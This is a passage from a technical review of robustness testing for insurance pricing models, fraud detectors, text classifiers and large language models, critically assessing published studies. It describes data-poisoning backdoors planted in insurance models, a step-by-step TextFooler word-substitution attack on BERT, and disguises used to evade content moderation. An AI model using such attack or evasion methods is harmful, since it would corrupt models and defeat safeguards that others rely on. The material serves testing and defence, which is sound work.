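For the invented tariff, the sum is 480, because the drop of 240 counts once at age 24 and once at 25. If the factor fell by 0.1 a year instead, from 1.8 at age 20 to 1.0 at age 28, the premium would drop by 30 each year and the sum would be 60. The lower sum means that the second tariff is smoother, but it doesn't show whether that tariff matches the claims better.

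### Directional rules for premiums

For some columns, actuaries know whether a higher value should raise or lower the price, even if they don't know by how much. A bonus-malus score reflects a driver's claims history, and Laub and colleagues expect a worse score generally to raise the premium. A larger deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays, shouldn't make a policy more expensive. No single rule works for age, because claims costs tend to fall after the first years of driving and rise again in old age.

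If a test worsens a customer's score by one class and the price falls, the test should record by how much. A drop of 1 may only reflect rounding, but a drop of 100 gives customers a reason to prefer a worse record.

Passing this test on sampled records doesn't prove that the rule holds between them. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) addresses this for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. The bond's price shouldn't rise when disasters become more frequent, so the training objective includes the penalty

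μ · E[ max(∂C/∂λ, 0) ]

where C is the predicted price, λ is the frequency of disasters and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The average, E, covers the whole range of possible inputs. In theory, a penalty of zero therefore rules out violations everywhere. In practice, a program would usually estimate the average from a sample, so a measured zero could still hide a small region where the price moves the wrong way.

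Laub and colleagues object that a penalty doesn't guarantee the rule, because training also optimizes the other parts of the objective. Their model has a small component for each factor and each selected pair of factors, and adds up the results. For a factor with a known direction, the component is a lattice, a grid of values with interpolation between them. If the values for three bonus-malus classes are 0, 0.2 and 0.5, the lattice gives 0.35 halfway between the last two. Training may change the three values but must keep them in ascending order, so a worse score can't lower the price at any point.

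Because of this guarantee, testers don't need to search for violations in that column, except to check that the software works as intended. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to several columns at once. For instance, a driver with one more year of experience is also a year older, so a tester should change both columns together.

Another kind of rule compares two customers. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) proposes prices that balance accuracy against fairness and proves that, for any fixed α above 0 and up to 1, its optimal prices preserve the order of risk. If two customers have expected costs of 300 and 540, a fairness adjustment might set their premiums at 340 and 500, but it mustn't charge the riskier customer less. A program can check this for millions of pairs without knowing anyone's correct price. The check needs a trustworthy estimate of each customer's risk, and if that estimate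 comes from the model under test, the check covers only the fairness adjustment.

### Postcodes, rare records and protected traits

Laub and colleagues mention occupations, postcodes and vehicle models as columns with very many categories. One-hot encoding places neighbouring postcodes as far apart as postcodes at opposite ends of the country. It makes more sense to base the budget on geography, so that the program moves a customer to each neighbouring postcode, keeps the rest of the record the same and reports the largest change in price.

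Some models use embeddings, which replace each category with a short list of learned numbers. As with one-hot columns, swapping whole categories is safer than running a gradient search on those numbers.

A large difference between neighbouring postcodes may reflect a real difference in theft or traffic, or just chance. In a postcode with 20 of the invented insurer's drivers, the expected cost is 6,000 a year, or 300 per driver. One additional claim of 30,000 raises that average to 1,800. To find out how much a price depends on one record, a tester has to change the training data and retrain the model.

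In a health insurance experiment, Kühlem and colleagues, some of whom work at the German insurer Debeka, studied backdoors, which an attacker creates by planting records in the training data so that a chosen pattern later produces a favourable output. One planted record described a smoker with heart disease and diabetes but listed a claim of only 12,645. Adding a single copy to 11,123 training records roughly halved the model's prediction for that person. Predictions also fell quickly for other people with the same disease, city and job. The mean squared error on the test data barely changed, so an ordinary accuracy check wouldn't have revealed the problem.

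The planted records were unusual, and basic validation might have caught some of them. One listed an age of 74, although ages in the dataset run from 18 to 64. The dataset's origin is unknown, but the experiment shows that a model can learn a price for a rare combination from very little evidence, whether that evidence comes from an attacker or from an honest customer who had an unusual year.

Postcodes can also stand in for protected traits such as ethnicity. A simple invariance test changes the trait and requires the price to stay the same. A model that doesn't take the trait as an input passes automatically, even if postcode and occupation together largely reveal it. Swapping postcodes shows how much the price depends on where someone lives, but not whether that dependence reflects accident risk or the make-up of the neighbourhood.

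A more informative test compares premiums between groups of customers with similar expected costs. This requires data on the trait that defines the groups, which many insurers don't hold and often aren't allowed to use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes such tests somewhat easier. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The regulation extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems.

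### Applicants who misreport

An applicant can lower a premium by understating their annual mileage or giving a relative's address in a cheaper area. How much they can misstate depends on what the insurer can check. Kühlem and colleagues note that a health insurance applicant can misstate their weight slightly without raising suspicion. A false age would invalidate the contract, and a motor insurer can easily disprove a false weight for a car.

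A test can give each column its own limit, such as 5 kg for weight and nothing for age, instead of marking every column as either free or frozen. The usual domain constraints still apply. For example, one planted record in the health data lists a weight of 73, presumably in kilograms, and a body mass index of 32. If the applicant claims to weigh 68, the index has to fall to 29.8.

The natural score is the most that an applicant could save with a plausible lie:

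saving(x) = M(x) − min over z in L(x) of M(z)

where x is the true record and L(x) is the set of false records that the insurer would accept. Suppose that driving 20,000 km a year multiplies the pure premium by 1.2 and driving 10,000 km leaves it unchanged. A driver who halves their declared mileage then pays 300 instead of 360 and saves 60.

A low score isn't necessarily good. A model that ignores mileage gives customers no reason to lie about it, but it overcharges people who drive little and undercharges those who drive a lot. As with loan applications, the right response depends on whether the customer is telling the truth. Checking the odometer can help establish that, while making the model less sensitive to mileage can't.

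*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) tries to make the model itself resistant to falsified data. Its training method in effect alternates between a modeller, who chooses a prediction function, and an adversary, who then falsifies data to change the prediction. When several falsifications serve the adversary equally well, the method assumes the adversary picks the one that hurts the modeller most. Constraints keep the false data plausible, since training against implausible data may make the model less accurate on other data. The experiments used data on wine quality and property prices, so they don't show how well the method would work on insurance applications.

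### Tests on claims data

Few tests of insurance claims models have been published, and the most striking results have serious limits. *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2023) uses mammograms as its example, not tables of claims or prices. An imagined fraudster alters a scan so that a benign tumour looks malignant and the insurer pays more.

Amerirad and colleagues took 116 abnormal scans from a public collection, 64 benign and 52 malignant, and trained an image classifier to tell them apart. When they attacked it with PGD, its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 69.1% at an ε of 0.005 and 51.2% at 0.010. Labeling every scan benign would give 55% accuracy. They note that larger changes fool the classifier more often but are easier for a trained person to see.

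The test set was probably not independent enough of the training data. All the accuracies the team reports for the PGD attack correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 123, but there were only 116 original scans, so the test set probably included rotated copies that the team had made to enlarge the dataset. If copies of the same scan appeared in both the training and test data, the accuracy without an attack is too high. The experiment applies the ordinary image test to an insurance problem and provides no evidence about tabular models. For insurers in general, Amerirad and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis of the input data, since actuaries know what size of change is plausible.

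In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, Pang and Li (2025) used a table with 1,000 records and 38 columns. Column names such as "vehicle_claim" suggest motor insurance, despite the title. They trained a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into artificial claims, and rewarded it when the fraud detector gave the desired answer. They report a 99% success rate against both XGBoost and a neural network.

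We can learn little about real fraud from that figure. The generator starts from random numbers, and Pang and Li set no limit on how far its output can be from a real claim, although they describe their attack as a subtle modification of real claims. They also don't describe any check that the artificial claims could exist. Nobody filed these claims, so they are neither honest nor fraudulent, and a detector that clears one hasn't clearly made a mistake.

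Their comparison attacks do start from real records. At an ε of 0.5, three gradient attacks and random noise each reduced the neural network's accuracy from 75% to between 29.4% and 29.7%. These near-identical results suggest that ε was too large for the direction of the change to matter much. Random noise reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 81.4% to 7%, but the program kept trying new noise until the prediction was wrong, so this was a black-box search and not a test of ordinary errors.

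Kühlem and colleagues used a larger set of 15,420 motor claims, 6% of them fraudulent. Their gradient-boosted trees caught 88 of the 92 frauds in the test data but also flagged 639 of 1,450 honest claims. Backdoors were much harder to create here than in the health data. Getting a planted record past the detector usually took at least 200 copies of it among about 12,000 training records. The main exception took 40 copies against the neural network and relied on a make of car, misspelled "Mecedes", that appeared only three times in the training data.

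Kühlem and colleagues suggest that this resistance may be partly due to how many claims the models flag. When a model flags almost half of all claims, an attacker has to change a fraudulent claim more to get it cleared. Reports of a claims model's robustness score should therefore include its number of false alarms. A more realistic input test would start from confirmed frauds and use the same kind of mask and repair as the strictest payment fraud tests.

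### Legal duties

Article 15 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and must include, where appropriate, protections against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. In substance, these requirements cover both corruption and worst-case tests, but the article does not specify which perturbations to test, how large they may be, or what result counts as a pass.

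Whether Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to a model depends on the model's use. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing or assessing risk for individuals in life and health insurance, but not motor or home insurance. The credit entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and the list has no entry for private insurers' claims fraud detectors. Article 15 would therefore normally cover a bank's credit model but not its payment fraud detector.

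These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. In the regulation's recitals, the European Union gives late technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Until those standards exist, lenders and insurers have to decide for themselves what level of robustness is appropriate and be able to defend their choice.

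In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on AI systems in insurance that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. In it, EIOPA interprets existing insurance law and asks for safeguards in proportion to the risk, including for robustness. According to Amerirad and colleagues, EIOPA's earlier position required systems to be fit for purpose, regularly maintained and tested, and run on infrastructure secure against cyberattacks.

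In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, which takes effect only in states that issue it. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI that includes testing for errors and unfair discrimination. The bulletin covers both pricing and fraud detection. Like Article 15, it leaves the size of the perturbation and the tolerable change in price to the insurer.

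## Text classifiers under typos, synonyms and templates

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a few classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, much as an image classifier labels a photograph. A program can test an image classifier by changing every pixel too slightly for anyone to notice. This doesn't work for text, because two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. A tester therefore has to decide which visible changes leave the label correct. The number of edits is a poor guide, because adding a single "not" can reverse the correct label, while changing "a good film" to "an enjoyable movie" replaces every word and preserves it.

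Morris and colleagues describe four limits a tester can set: the new text must keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original in spelling, or look unaltered to a reader. The right combination depends on who would make the change. A student trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but a spammer can misspell freely as long as people understand the message. A change that keeps the meaning can still change the label. If a classifier separates modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" may move a sentence into the other class.

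### A word-substitution attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms. It needs only the classifier's predicted probabilities.

1. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. The importance of word w in text X with label Y is I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), where F_Y is the probability of class Y. If the deletion changes the predicted class, the program adds the rise in the new class's probability.
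2. It sorts the words by importance and skips common ones such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important remaining word, it collects up to 50 candidates from a list of word embeddings, in which words with similar meanings have similar numbers. Each candidate needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word, on a scale where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.
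4. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
5. It puts each remaining candidate into the text, converts the whole text into numbers with a second model, and discards the candidate if the similarity to the earlier text is too low.
6. If any surviving candidate flips the prediction, the program keeps the one that gives the most similar text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's probability most and returns to step 3 with the next word.

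Morris and colleagues report the result of one such attack on the short review "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". The classifier was BERT, a 2018 language model that developers fine-tune, or train further on labelled examples of one task. It gave the review an 83.9% probability of being negative.

The intermediate numbers are invented. Suppose that deleting "ho-hum" lowers this probability to 70%, and deleting "hardly" lowers it to 30%. The importance of "ho-hum" is 0.839 − 0.70 = 0.139. Deleting "hardly" also changes the class, so its importance is 0.539 + 0.539 = 1.078, and the program starts with that word. The candidate replacements might include "scarcely", "barely" and "just". They could well pass both filters, because all three are adverbs and seven of the eight words stay the same. "Scarcely" and "barely" leave the review negative, but "just" makes it positive,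 so the search ends with "always watchable yet just memorable". BERT in fact classified this version as positive with 99.8% probability.

Replacing "hardly" with "just" changed the meaning. The words are close in "I had hardly sat down", but "hardly memorable" means forgettable and "just memorable" does not. BERT's new answer is at least defensible, yet the attack counts it as an error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that TextFooler sometimes picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. Small shifts in meaning may also add up, because although they describe comparing each candidate text with the original, their published algorithm compares it with the current version, which may already contain several replacements.

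The attack is very effective if judged only by how many predictions it flips. Jin and colleagues ran it on 1,000 texts from each dataset. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, with 16.7% of the words changed. On the longer reviews in IMDB, it fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% changed. Much of the drop is due to the ranking step. When the program changed the same share of words in MR but chose them at random, accuracy was still 68.3%.

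### How many altered texts keep their label

Jin and colleagues also had people check 100 reviews altered to fool an older network. People gave the altered and original reviews the same label in 92% of cases. They rated the similarity of the pairs at 0.91 on average, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar).

Morris and colleagues suspected that the word "similar" was too lenient, since people may call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. They asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each of 100 successful attacks per method and dataset. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of GeneticAttack, an evolutionary search, averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's texts had more errors than the originals.

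They then used further ratings to choose stricter limits, and raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts. They also added the grammar checker and reran the same search on BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
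| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The sentence pairs are labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other, and nobody rated their meaning. Most of the original attack's success depended on changes that the strict limits exclude. Removing the word limit raised success on MR the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar check.

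These results don't show that BERT resists every change that keeps the meaning. The search tried only single-word replacements, the strict limits probably reject some harmless ones, and individual texts can fail even when the average rating is 4. But the results do make success rates from different papers hard to compare. Morris and colleagues used TextAttack, the attack library with swappable parts, to run two search methods under identical limits. GeneticAttack's search did slightly better than TextFooler's under both the original limits (95.0% against 91.1%) and the strict ones (12.0% against 10.6%), though it needed more than 40 times as many predictions. TextFooler's higher published success rate came from looser limits, not a better search.

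Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran a larger human check for AdvGLUE, the benchmark they present in *Adversarial GLUE*. They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and had five people label each generated text that passed automatic filters. They kept a text if at least four of the five gave it the same label as the original text.

Their abstract reports that around 90% of generated texts change the meaning or mislead people. That overstates the problem, because automatic filters removed most of the rejected texts before any person saw them. The filters rejected word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words, and attacks that fooled one model but not two others, even though the latter can still be valid.

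The paper's stage-by-stage figures allow a fairer estimate. Of every 100 word-level attacks on film reviews, the filters removed about 78. Annotators saw the other 22 and rejected 53% of them, or about 12. Across the five tasks, they rejected 53% to 71% of the attacks they saw.

Some of those rejections would have happened without any attack. The average annotator judged 89.2% of unaltered film reviews and 80.4% of unaltered MNLI pairs correctly. If annotators' mistakes were independent, the four-out-of-five rule would reject about 9% of these reviews and 25% of these pairs. It rejected 53% of attacked reviews and 71% of attacked pairs, so the attacks account for most of the rejections.

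Typos preserved meaning much better than synonyms. Annotators rejected about 22% of the film reviews altered by TextBugger, which misspells important words, compared with 63% of those altered by TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. Readers can work out that "bybble" was "bubble", but they can't tell that "just" replaced "hardly". *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which studies the text component of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, excludes word-level attacks for this reason. It cites one word-level method whose developers found that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning. Character-level attacks need limits too, since changing one letter can turn "coat" into "boat".

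ELECTRA averaged 93.2 on the ordinary tasks but 41.7 on AdvGLUE, and DeBERTa, the best of the tested models, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. These scores can be used to rank models on hard cases, but they don't estimate how often a model would fail on ordinary text. The benchmark keeps generated attacks only if they have already fooled versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, and it adds examples that people wrote to be difficult.

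### Templates with known answers

CheckList avoids much of the validity problem by having a person decide the right answer before the program generates any text. The method, described in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), starts with a table whose rows are language skills, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. Two of these types, invariance and directional tests, are metamorphic relations, so they need no labels.

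| Type | What the tester does | Example | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple texts with known labels | "The food is not poor." | It predicts positive or neutral |
| Invariance | Changes something irrelevant | "thanks" becomes "thakns" | The prediction stays the same |
| Directional | Adds something with a known effect | "You are lame." at the end of a tweet to an airline | The sentiment doesn't become more positive |

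Testers use templates to produce the texts in bulk. A tester might write "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and supply three negations, four verbs and five things, which a program combines into 60 negative sentences. A language model can suggest more words for each gap, and the tester deletes the unsuitable ones.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed between 3.8% and 10.4% of predictions. On negated sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three services had failure rates between 90.4% and 100%, compared with 84.8% for BERT and 7.2% for RoBERTa. But BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the negated sentences in its usual test data, where other words may often indicate the sentiment.

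Some of the other failure rates are less informative. BERT failed 98.4% of tests on neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", but its training data had no neutral class, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted middling probabilities as neutral. A failure rate also depends on which sentences the tester thought of. A model that fails every test from one template can't handle that construction, but the failure rate doesn't show how often customers write it.

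To find out whether the method helps people, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received short descriptions of the skills, and six received both the descriptions and the template tools. All 18 wrote only minimum functionality tests.

| Average per person | Unaided | Skill descriptions | Descriptions and templates |
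|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Texts per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Skills covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the additional bugs people found came from the descriptions. Templates multiplied the number of texts by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, which could easily be chance with groups of six. A plain list of things to check may therefore be the most valuable part of CheckList, and it takes almost no effort to copy. The participants judged for themselves which bugs were worth fixing, but a new person who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical totals.

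Microsoft's own team also tried the method in a session of about five hours. They came up with around 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs they hadn't known about, although their service had already been tested extensively. Ribeiro and colleagues helped write those tests and don't say how many bugs the team found.

### Disguised abuse and spam

Content moderation software has to recognise abuse, spam and pornography from people who try to hide it. Synonym attacks imitate these people poorly, because the altered message usually still contains the offensive word. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is based on how people actually disguise messages. Three annotators read 2,000 messages in English and Chinese and found 1,476 toxic ones, of which 121 contained deliberate disguises.

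The researchers derived eleven perturbations from these 121 messages. The most common, swapping a word for one that sounds the same, such as "nite" for "night", appeared in 36.4% of the messages. Others included abbreviations, words from another language, look-alike characters, asterisks in place of letters, and harmless sentences around the toxic one. The evidence for some is slight. For example, joining two characters into one that looks similar appeared in only one message (0.8%).

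The test program picks words that are much more frequent in toxic messages than in general text, disguises them and checks that the software still flags the message. The altered text may look strange, since the sender cares only that readers understand it. This makes the oracle more reliable than in a synonym attack, though some disguises can make the words unreadable to people.

The highest error rate for each company's software was 83.9% for Google, 82.5% for Huawei and 51% for Baidu. Training one of the academic models on the disguised messages reduced its error rate to between 0% and 5.9% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary messages. That test used the same eleven types of disguise, so it doesn't show how well the model would handle new types, which spammers have good reason to invent.

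The tests also cover only toxic messages, so software that blocked everything would pass them all. Accuracy on ordinary messages rules out that extreme, but a retrained model might still learn to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of abuse and block harmless posts from teenagers or people writing in a second language. A tester could check this by applying the same eleven disguises to harmless messages and counting how many the software flags.

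### A common format for text tests

By 2021, a team that wanted attacks, templates and ordinary accuracy figures had to combine several tools. TextAttack generated attacks, while CheckList generated texts from templates but had no attacks. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) aimed to combine these methods in one toolkit. It treats every test as a "slice", a set of examples used to evaluate the model. A slice can be a subgroup of existing data (such as reviews under 50 words), a set of altered texts, the output of an attack, or a separate test set. One report then lists the model's performance on each slice.

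Goel and colleagues tried the toolkit with the team behind a commercial sentiment model at Salesforce. In three hours, they measured 172 slices and found that performance dropped on 12 of them, by up to 18%. With that many slices, a few small ones will show a drop by chance, so a team should report the number of examples with each figure and confirm any drop on new data before changing the model.

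Goel and colleagues argue that existing tools, including CheckList, help people write tests but hardly help them choose which to run. CheckList's user study partly contradicts this, since the tool's list of skills more than doubled the number of bugs people found. But the list doesn't help a team choose between a template test and an attack, and Goel and colleagues offer only general advice on that choice, based on the task, purpose and available resources.

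Few developers published such results. In September 2020, Goel and colleagues checked all 3,301 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that only 6% had any evaluation information.

### Current classifiers and language models

The failure rates from 2019 to 2023 come from old models, and the companies have had years to change their services, so the rates do not show how a current product would perform. The tests may still be relevant because fine-tuned classifiers remain in use and may have the same weaknesses.

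The best recent support for this is *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), which fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to tell machine-written Korean essays from human ones. The detector was very accurate on clean essays, but its accuracy fell almost to chance once the typo rate passed 3%. Another detector, which measures linguistic features, declined more slowly and was the more accurate of the two from a typo rate of about 4%.

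The test added typos only to the machine-written essays, which imitates someone trying to avoid detection. It is less clear that the test measures ordinary fragility, as the paper suggests, because typos are reasonable evidence of a human writer. A detector that shifts towards "human" in response to them isn't simply making an error. Adding the same typos to the human essays would help to show whether the detector is fragile or is using typos as evidence. The rival detector comes from the same paper, so an independent comparison would be useful.

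Researchers are also still developing defences. *S-GBT* (2026) concerns certified robustness to word substitution, a proof that no replacement from a fixed list of synonyms changes the prediction. The value of such a proof depends on the list. If the list gives "just" as a synonym of "hardly", a model must treat the two alike to be certified, and the proof doesn't cover synonyms the list omits.

Instead of fine-tuning a classifier, a developer can now describe the classes in a prompt and have a large language model choose one. The results above don't show how many companies still rely on fine-tuned classifiers. The evidence on how well large language models handle typos is mixed. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, resisted misspellings best and came close to human performance. According to *Token Constraint Decoding Improves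 Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025), larger models are somewhat resilient, but even small misspellings such as "libarary" significantly reduce the performance of both large and small models. Those comparisons include translation and question answering, so they are weak evidence about how reliably a current model would label misspelled reviews.

Measuring only a model's output may also hide differences between perturbations. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares how six kinds of text change, including typos, synonyms and shuffled words, affect the internal computation of language models, because two changes with similar effects on the output can disrupt different parts of that computation. If they do, a model that passes a typo test might still fail a synonym test.

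The older attacks need some adaptation for these models. TextFooler ranks words by small changes in probability, which it can't do if a supplier's interface returns only a label. It also needs an average of 1,134 predictions for each IMDB review with BERT, so testing 1,000 reviews would take more than a million calls to a paid service.

CheckList's minimum functionality tests are easier to reuse because they need only labels and one model call per text. But Ribeiro and colleagues published their tests in 2020, and newer models may have been trained on them, so a tester should write new templates. When the classifier is a language model, the tester can also perturb the prompt, since rewording it can change the label the model gives to an unchanged text.

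## Large language models under reworded prompts

People word the same question to a large language model in different ways, sometimes with spelling mistakes or stray quotation marks. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models, usually contains only one wording of each question, so its score doesn't show whether a model would still answer correctly if someone worded the question differently.

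By 2023, researchers had documented that small changes to a prompt can affect a language model's accuracy. FormatSpread, by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, changed only formatting details such as capitals, spaces and separators, and the models' accuracy varied widely. PromptBench combined altered prompts and other tests in one software library.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much of a model's inconsistency comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. The figures below come from the October revision of the paper, which was first published in March 2026.

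### Eight benchmarks and fifteen changes

Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice. MMLU covers school and university subjects, ARC covers school science, GPQA covers graduate-level science, MathQA covers mathematics, and LogiQA covers logic. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer wrongly. For the other two, the model writes short programs (HumanEval) and worked solutions to maths problems (GSM8K).

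The researchers tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen3 families, whose parameters anyone can download. They ran HumanEval and GSM8K on only two of the open-weight models, so the main results cover the six multiple-choice benchmarks. A smaller check on three models from the Gemma, Mistral and Phi families gave broadly similar results.

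The fifteen changes fall into four groups.

| Group | Changes | Main setting |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, dropped stop words such as "the", merged words, split words, and two kinds of extra spacing | Each word has a 50% chance of a typo, or a 30% chance of a split or merge |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Five characters at each end |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase added to the prompt | Added once |
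| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new grammar or a free rewrite | GPT-4o writes the new text |

The typo setting puts typos in half of the words, which is more than most people make. Its results therefore show how models perform on very messy text and probably overstate the effect of ordinary typing.

### Whether the questions kept their answers

Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the original answer stays correct and the question still contains everything needed to find it. Their program does not add typos to equations. Three experts checked the four riskiest word-level changes (typos, dropped stop words, merges and splits), using 35 questions for each change and benchmark. The researchers also used GPT-5, with medium reasoning, to check a larger sample of 2,400 questions. It flagged five (0.2%) as having lost essential information, in some cases because the change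 had damaged a phrase such as "greater than".

The real share of damaged questions may well be higher. The experts agreed on 89.2% of the questions. To disagree on the rest, they must have marked an average of at least 3 or 4% of all questions as damaged, many times the judge's rate. If 4% of questions became unanswerable, and a model that had answered 79% of those correctly now had to guess among four options, its overall accuracy would fall by about two points without any weakness in the model.

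The experts rated the paraphrases separately on a five-point scale, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5.

### Separating difficulty from wording

Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in wording j, and 0 otherwise. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of these results into two parts:

V_item = Varᵢ( meanⱼ Yᵢⱼ )

V_wording = meanᵢ( Varⱼ Yᵢⱼ )

The item variance measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, averaged over wordings. The wording variance measures how much the result for a single question changes from one wording to another. The brittleness score is the wording variance as a share of the total:

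V_wording / (V_item + V_wording)

Suppose a model answers two questions, each worded four ways. It gets one right in all four wordings and the other right in two. The averages are 1 and 0.5, both 0.25 from their mean of 0.75, so the item variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance across wordings is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, so the wording variance is their average, 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125/(0.0625 + 0.125), or two thirds.

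Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models.

These shares don't measure how often a model changes its answer. A strong model that always gets 98 of 100 questions right, and gets the other two right in half of the wordings, would have a brittleness score of 51%. A weaker model that always gets 50 right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets ten right in only some wordings would be unstable on five times as many questions. Yet it would score only 10%, because the questions differ much more in difficulty for it. The wording variance itself, or a count of the unstable questions, is a better measure of a model's reliability.

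The same problem affects benchmark scores. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from wording. Romanou and colleagues suggest that modern models have reached similar levels on these tests, so robustness is now the main difference between them. Guessing could produce the same pattern on a hard benchmark like GPQA. A model that doesn't know the answer may pick a different letter each time the wording changes, which would raise the wording variance even if no wording were harder to understand.

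### How far accuracy fell

The table shows accuracy on unaltered questions and the largest average drop in each group, in percentage points. The prompts contained no solved examples. In the names of the open-weight models, the number before the B is the parameter count in billions.

| Model | Unaltered | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
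| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Each figure is a model's largest drop across several changes to the text. Claude Opus 4.5 lost most when random runs of spaces interrupted the text, and GPT-5 lost most when the text contained typos. The gap between the two models is also uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the word-level drop ran from 4.22 to 10.12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4.08 to 17.22 for GPT-5.

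The revised paper reports that average performance can fall by up to about 21%. This matches the result for Llama 3.1-8B with quotation marks around the prompt, where accuracy fell by 21.61 percentage points, about half its original level. The March version gave a maximum of about 12%, which other papers still cite. When the prompt included a few solved examples, quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 27.34 points, more than either maximum.

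Some of these errors may be missing or unreadable answers. With solved examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1-8B answered only 10.67% of the questions correctly, while guessing among four letters would give about 25%. According to the main text, an open-weight model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, which should rule out missing answers. However, an appendix describes a program that accepts a letter only if it appears inside a special tag. If that program produced these scores, a correct answer without the tag would have been marked wrong. Testers should therefore report the share of unreadable answers separately from the share of wrong ones.

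Mild changes can also add up. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in a row to MMLU questions, some combinations lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%.

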